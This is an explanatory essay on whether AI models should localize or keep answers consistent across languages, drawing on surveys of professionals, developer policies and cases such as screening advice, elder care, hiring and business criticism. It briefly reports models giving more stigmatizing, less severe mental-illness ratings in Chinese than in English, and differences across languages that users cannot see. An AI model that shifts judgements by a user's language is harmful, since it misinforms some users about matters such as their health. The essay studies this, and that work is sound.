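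A training method aimed at the actual fault would state the user's identity in the prompts. The model would see the same question from a Mexican user in Spanish, Korean and English. For questions about local facts, the training would reward the answer that is right for Mexico in all three languages, and people there can supply it. For questions about values, on which Mexicans disagree, it could reward giving the same advice in each language without prescribing the advice, though raters would have to check that the advice still took account of what the user had said.

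The training should also include prompts that don't state the user's identity and penalise changes to those answers, so that researchers don't accidentally decide whether those answers should agree across languages. Afterwards, researchers would test combinations the model hasn't seen, such as a Greek user writing in Indonesian. They would need to report how often the answers agree across languages, how often they fit the stated identity, and how much the answers without a stated identity have changed.

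## When answers should differ and when they should not

When users say where they live, a model has better information than their language provides. Most prompts don't include a location, so a developer has to decide whether a question in Hindi should get an answer that suits a typical Hindi speaker or the same answer an English speaker would get.

### The case for localization

Localization means fitting a model's answers to the place or culture of its users. The argument for basing it on the language of the prompt has three premises:

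1. Some questions have different right answers for people in different situations.
2. The language of a prompt is evidence of the user's situation.
3. A model without better evidence should use the evidence it has.

If all three are true, a model should sometimes answer the same question differently in German and English.

The right answer to a question about local facts, such as which number to call in an emergency, clearly depends on the situation. For questions about values, it matters what counts as part of the situation. Someone deciding whether to move in with a sick parent needs to know what care the state provides and how relatives are likely to react, both of which differ between countries. Their own values matter too. But what most people in the country believe about such duties doesn't settle what this person should do, unless right and wrong depend on majority opinion, and that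 claim is far more contested than the rest of the argument.

A prompt in Estonian very probably comes from someone with ties to Estonia, while one in English or Spanish could come from dozens of countries. Guessing a user's values from their country adds more uncertainty. For example, agreement that work is a duty towards society is only 14 percentage points higher in Germany than in the United Kingdom. Even if every English prompt came from the UK and every German one from Germany, language would be weak evidence of whether a user agrees, and a model that assumed all its German users agreed would be wrong for a quarter of them.

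A model can also use weak evidence without treating it as certain. It can ask where the user lives, or answer for the likeliest country and say so. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells them to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If p is the probability that the model's best guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of asking, the model should ask when

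(1 − p) × L > c.

The table gives invented examples in which asking always costs 1.

| Question | Chance that the guess is right | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which novel to read next, in Spanish | 40% | 1 | 0.6 | Guess |
| Date of a public holiday, in Estonian | 95% | 5 | 0.25 | Guess |
| Age for cancer screening, in Estonian | 95% | 40 | 2 | Ask |
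| Age for cancer screening, in Spanish | 30% | 40 | 28 | Ask |

When the stakes are high enough, a model shouldn't silently guess the user's country from their language, even if the guess would be right 95% of the time. Stating the assumption is often better than guessing silently or asking first, because the user gets an answer at once and can correct the assumption. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about colleges in Rochester. The model should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant a different Rochester.

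On questions of value, a model can present several views instead of guessing which one the user holds. This reduces the need for localization, but somebody still has to decide which views to include and how much attention each gets. OpenAI tells its models to divide attention according to how widely people accept a view and how well the evidence supports it. Acceptance differs between Germany and Nigeria, so even a balanced answer depends on which population is used to measure it.

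### The case for consistency

The argument for consistency is based on fairness. A model should give two people different judgements only if they differ in some relevant way. The language someone writes in is rarely relevant in itself, so people who differ only in language should usually get the same judgement.

Supporters of localization can accept all of this. They treat language as a sign of relevant differences, such as living under another health system. The disagreement is about how far a model may rely on language in this way. If it gives Hindi speakers the advice that suits most of them, it gives the wrong advice to those who differ from the majority, and people who are questioning a local norm may be among the most likely to ask a chatbot about it. But an answer written with Americans in mind also relies on a guess about who is asking, and that guess is probably less accurate for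 a Hindi speaker.

Critics also object that researchers often call answers consistent when they match the English ones. Bui and colleagues reviewed multilingual tests of medical knowledge and found that most researchers translate existing questions and keep the original answers. One Japanese test uses English answers as the standard. A study of health advice in several languages counted departures from the English answer as a safety problem and concluded that asking in English is better. Two other tests instead took their answers from a Spanish medical licensing exam and applied them in other languages without consulting doctors elsewhere.

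This is an objection to letting one country set the standard, and developers can address it without giving up consistency. For example, native-speaking ophthalmologists wrote the questions for a seven-language test of eye medicine in parallel and tried to keep them neutral between regions.

Some differences between languages are hard to defend on any view. Bui and colleagues describe a study by Xu and Hu in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 made more stigmatizing judgements about mental illness in Chinese than in English and rated depression as less severe. The comparison can't show which language's ratings were accurate. But if two patients with the same symptoms get different severity ratings because they used different languages, at least one of them is being misinformed about how ill they are.

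### Differences that users cannot see

Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that users can't react to a difference they don't know about, which is also a political argument for consistency. The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can discipline an organisation, leaving and complaining, and hidden differences rule out both.

Companies may also have little reason to look for these differences themselves. Checking political answers costs money in every language, while regulators, public benchmarks and academic audits concentrate almost entirely on English. Even a study that drew conclusions about Brazilian voters used English prompts. A company that spends where scrutiny is greatest will therefore check its English answers most carefully.

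Levy Yeyati and colleagues have no data on what companies spend, so this part of the argument is a hypothesis. They also mention contrary evidence from Weeber and colleagues, who found that political training in English carries over to other languages. Work on English answers may therefore also improve answers in other languages, at least closely related ones.

Differences in a chatbot's answers are harder to discover between languages than between individuals who share a language. Users can't see each other's conversations in either case, but a journalist or regulator can test a chatbot in their own language, whereas comparing two languages requires people who read both and measurements that are comparable across them.

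The argument is a stronger objection to keeping differences between languages secret than to the differences themselves. If companies published their results for each language, people could object to some differences and accept others. The argument is strongest where speakers of different languages make a decision together. German- and Romansh-speaking Swiss vote on the same proposals under the same constitution, so local circumstances can't justify a model that recommends "yes" far more often in one language than in the other.

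### What doctors, language technologists and anthropologists prefer

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between the two policies for medical questions. One statement was that the language should not influence the answer, which should rest only on current scientific knowledge. The other was that language is part of cultural identity and that the answer should follow the medical practices of the culture the language belongs to. Of the respondents, 170 worked in medicine, 121 worked in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops language software, and 57 were anthropologists. They were recruited through professional networks and the paid survey platform Prolific.

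The researchers also had 11 open models answer the same question 20 times in each role, such as a medical professional working in Spain. The table shows how often people and models chose consistency, averaged over the three countries.

| Profession | People | Models in that role, asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropology | 19% | 16% |
| NLP | 61% | 80% |
| Medicine | 54% | 84% |

At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country preferred adaptation. Bui and colleagues attribute this to anthropologists' training, in which they learn to see cultural variation as normal and to be suspicious of universal claims. The medical professionals and NLP respondents were divided. Of these six groups, two in each country, only German medical professionals differed significantly from an even split, with 65% preferring consistency. The groups are small, however. If we combine the NLP respondents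 from all three countries, they lean towards consistency by a margin that chance would produce only about 3% of the time.

Among medical professionals, 35% preferred adaptation in Germany, 47% in Spain and 57% in the United States. The difference between Germany and the United States is statistically significant, but only borderline after correcting for the comparison of three countries. Bui and colleagues suggest that culture gets more attention in American medicine, and they found that the countries rank in the same order by the share of medical articles on cultural topics. This is weak support, because the rankings of three countries would match by chance one time in six.

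The two statements also left out a common position, that answers should be based on science but a patient in Madrid needs the Spanish guideline whatever language they write in. The most frequent theme in the 44 relevant comments, with 13 mentions, was that the medical content should stay the same while the way of communicating it may change. Eight people objected that language and culture are not the same thing, and seven worried that adaptation could introduce harmful bias. The survey therefore shows that professionals disagree, but not how many would accept different wording and reject different treatment. It also included no countries where traditional medicine has a larger role, and Bui and colleagues expect more support for adaptation there.

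The models exaggerated the support for consistency among medical and NLP professionals, though less in German (69% and 67%) and Spanish (79% and 74%). They also got the differences between countries wrong. American medical professionals favoured consistency least in the survey but most in the models' answers. When asked without an assigned role whether language should affect answers, Aya Expanse chose adaptation in all 20 English runs and all 20 German runs, but consistency in all 20 Spanish runs. Its choice depended on the language, or perhaps on the translation of the two statements.

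Bui and colleagues infer that deployed medical chatbots probably lean towards consistency. The data don't establish this, since a model's opinion about how to answer medical questions may not match how it answers them. The survey does show that developers can't replace these professionals with simulated ones.

Bui and colleagues found no study that measured whether people make better health decisions when a model adapts to local practice or when it gives everyone the same answer.

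### What developers have committed to

OpenAI's localization policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026), says that AI should reflect local norms and values as well as speak local languages. The company is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. Localization may affect ChatGPT's language or tone, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each reply must say what kind of information is missing and why. The policy partly answers the worry about hidden differences, but it covers only changes the company makes on purpose, not unintended shifts.

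The October 2025 Model Spec states the limit more technically. Except where the law requires more, localization in ChatGPT may override only the lowest level of rules, which OpenAI calls guidelines. Tone and style are guidelines, while truthfulness and objectivity rank higher. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that context alone can change the tone, but only an explicit instruction can change the higher defaults. Writing in Hindi isn't an explicit instruction to be less objective, so under these rules it could make a reply about euthanasia warmer but shouldn't change the balance of the arguments. OpenAI encourages companies that build their own products on its models to follow the same principles, but doesn't require them to.

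OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for updates in December 2025 and August 2026 mention changes such as rules for teenagers and false premises, but not localization. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it adds guidance on using context to understand what people want, and a default of following relevant social norms. Either could give models more room to adapt, depending on whether the language counts as context and whose norms are relevant. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the revision also drops most of the rules on style. Fewer written rules therefore cover the part of an answer that the February policy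 lets localization change. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, but this judgement is about the whole document and doesn't settle whether each limit on localization survived.

All of these are statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

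Anthropic has no comparable rule. Its constitution for Claude describes values such as warmth, caution and honesty, but Anthropic says the constitution doesn't specify how these should vary across languages. The company thinks deciding this requires weighing the views of the people who speak each language, and it doesn't yet know what kinds of variation they want. It also says it didn't deliberately choose the differences it measured, so an argument for localization doesn't automatically justify them. For example, Claude's extra warmth in Hindi may suit Hindi speakers, or it may be a side effect of having less Hindi training text.

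### Separating factual errors from local variation

*Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) describes MIND, a system built to help developers sort acceptable differences between languages from unacceptable ones. MIND looks for conflicts in the texts that a question-answering system draws on to answer in different languages. "What is jaundice?" should have the same answer in every language, but the answer to "Who assists in childbirth?" can differ, because in some places it is usually a doctor and in others a midwife. MIND flags both kinds of conflict for a person to review.

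They tested it on a bilingual system about maternal and infant health, and released a set of questions labelled for factual and cultural inconsistencies. They also tested it on data from other subjects and report that it reliably identified inconsistencies in every case.

Conflicts between answers are easier to find than to classify, and the two ways of misclassifying them cause different harms. Parents may miss a sign of illness if a reviewer classifies a false claim about jaundice as cultural, while classifying the answer about midwives as an error means the system will tell women about care they can't get. Developers should report the two mistakes separately, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which is more common. Bui and colleagues also note that two conflicting answers can both rest on credible evidence, in which case the reviewer has no error to correct.

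### How a drug works

The explanation of how ibuprofen reduces pain should be the same in every language. Drug names, comparisons and the amount of technical detail may vary. For example, Americans call paracetamol acetaminophen. Both camps can accept this, and Bui and colleagues use drug mechanisms as their example of knowledge that doesn't depend on place.

A model can explain in any language how practitioners of traditional medicine understand a remedy, as long as it doesn't present this as established pharmacology. The dispute is over what it should recommend when a user asks what to take. One study cited in a review found that models recommend Western treatments by default, even where African health systems would prescribe something else. A paper on a Chinese medical test likewise argues that translated English questions leave out traditional Chinese medicine. Whether a model should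 suggest traditional remedies when the user hasn't asked about them, and do so more often in Chinese than in English, remains contested.

### When to get screened

Advice on screening should follow the guidelines of the country where the user receives care. Health authorities and medical societies set these guidelines, and they reach different conclusions from much the same research. To decide who needs treatment for osteoporosis, for example, American doctors combine bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables. The tool in German-speaking countries uses bone density, age, sex and about 50 other variables. Bui and colleagues attribute such differences partly to economic conditions and local preferences.

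A question in German is therefore fairly good evidence of which osteoporosis guideline applies, while a question in English is poor evidence, because it could come from London or Lagos, and the American guideline isn't written for patients there. A model should name the country its advice is for and look up the current guideline instead of relying on memory. A study of colorectal cancer screening found that ChatGPT did not reliably give the recommendation for the right country. If the model identifies the country correctly, a German living in Chicago should get the American advice whether they ask in German or English, as the fixed-identity test requires.

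How much a model should say about other countries remains disputed. Suppose one country offers screening from age 50 and its neighbour, because of a larger health budget, offers it from 45. A 46-year-old in the first country who can afford a private test might want to know this, but telling everyone could lead to needless worry and unnecessary tests. Whichever policy a developer chooses, the model can apply it in every language, even though the recommended ages will differ.

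### Whether adult children must care for their parents

The answer may also vary with local facts, such as what the law requires of adult children, what a nursing home costs and whether relatives will break off contact with someone who refuses to care for a parent. The user's own beliefs matter most, and the language they write in is weak evidence of them. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a model should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives on a moral question without taking a side.

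Models are less uniform when they have to choose an answer. In Labat and colleagues' experiment, the duty to care for sick parents was among the items on which language affected the answers most. The gap-matching test can check whether the differences between languages on this item resemble those between populations, but a match would not show that the advice suits the person who asked.

Someone who favours adaptation can object that this neutrality isn't culturally neutral. If a model says "only you can decide", it treats the matter as one person's choice. Bui and colleagues describe workshops in Latin America where citizens and health professionals discussed health chatbots. The resulting design framework treats the family as the decision-maker. For people who see care this way, a better reply might begin by asking what the siblings and parents want. But that question could put pressure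 on a daughter who asked the chatbot because her family won't listen to her. A model could offer both approaches in every language, but it would still have to begin with one.

### Whether an employer may prefer men

An employer might ask a model whether the law allows a preference for men, or which of two applicants to hire. The legal answer has to vary by country, but the choice between applicants shouldn't depend on the language of the question or on the applicants' sex. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a model must not favour people because of protected traits "unless legally or contextually required", and neither users nor developers can override this rule.

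The main reason for consistency here is that the decision harms someone outside the conversation. If an employer writes in a language whose speakers mostly think men have more right to a scarce job, that opinion gives the female applicant no reason to accept being passed over. The women who want those jobs belong to the same society as the people who hold that opinion, so the average view doesn't represent everyone the decision affects. This is also a reply to defenders of localization, who may object that the rule imposes outside values on a society that disagrees with it.

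The exception for legal requirements is harder because some laws could bar women from certain jobs, and a model that follows them would treat applicants differently by sex. The model could describe such a law accurately without endorsing it, but if an employer asks for a shortlist, it also has to decide whether to include women.

OpenAI's rules are also less clear when someone asks for an opinion. Models should plainly call fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery, wrong. They should generally stay neutral on other moral questions, and the Model Spec doesn't specify whether sex discrimination counts as a fundamental violation. It is easier to help a woman who asks whether to apply for a job that a man also wants. The model can tell her about local obstacles and complaint procedures, which vary, but it should judge her suitability by the same standard in every language.

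### How bluntly to criticize

Anthropic's example of one business plan reviewed in two languages is the hardest case for a rule that separates tone from substance. The order of praise and criticism and the politeness of the wording may vary, but both replies should name the same serious faults and make the same recommendation. OpenAI's policy is similar, and under its October 2025 Model Spec, models should also give constructive criticism instead of flattery.

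The same wording can be stronger in one language than in another. Suppose, as an invented example, that "you may want to reconsider the lease" leads 80% of Hindi-speaking readers to conclude that they shouldn't sign, but only 50% of Russian-speaking readers, and that it takes a plain "don't sign" to bring the Russian figure up to 80%. Equally soft wording would then leave more Russian speakers with a bad lease. A developer who wants both groups to understand the same thing would have to make the Russian reply blunter, much as a survey translator matches the strength of an answer label rather than its dictionary meaning.

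Readers of each language should judge this, and developers can test both what they understood and which reply they preferred. Hindi speakers might prefer the softer reply but be more likely to sign the lease after reading it, and someone would then have to decide whether their preference or the outcome matters more. Preferences also vary among speakers of the same language, so a Hindi speaker who wants blunt criticism should be able to ask for it once and keep getting it.
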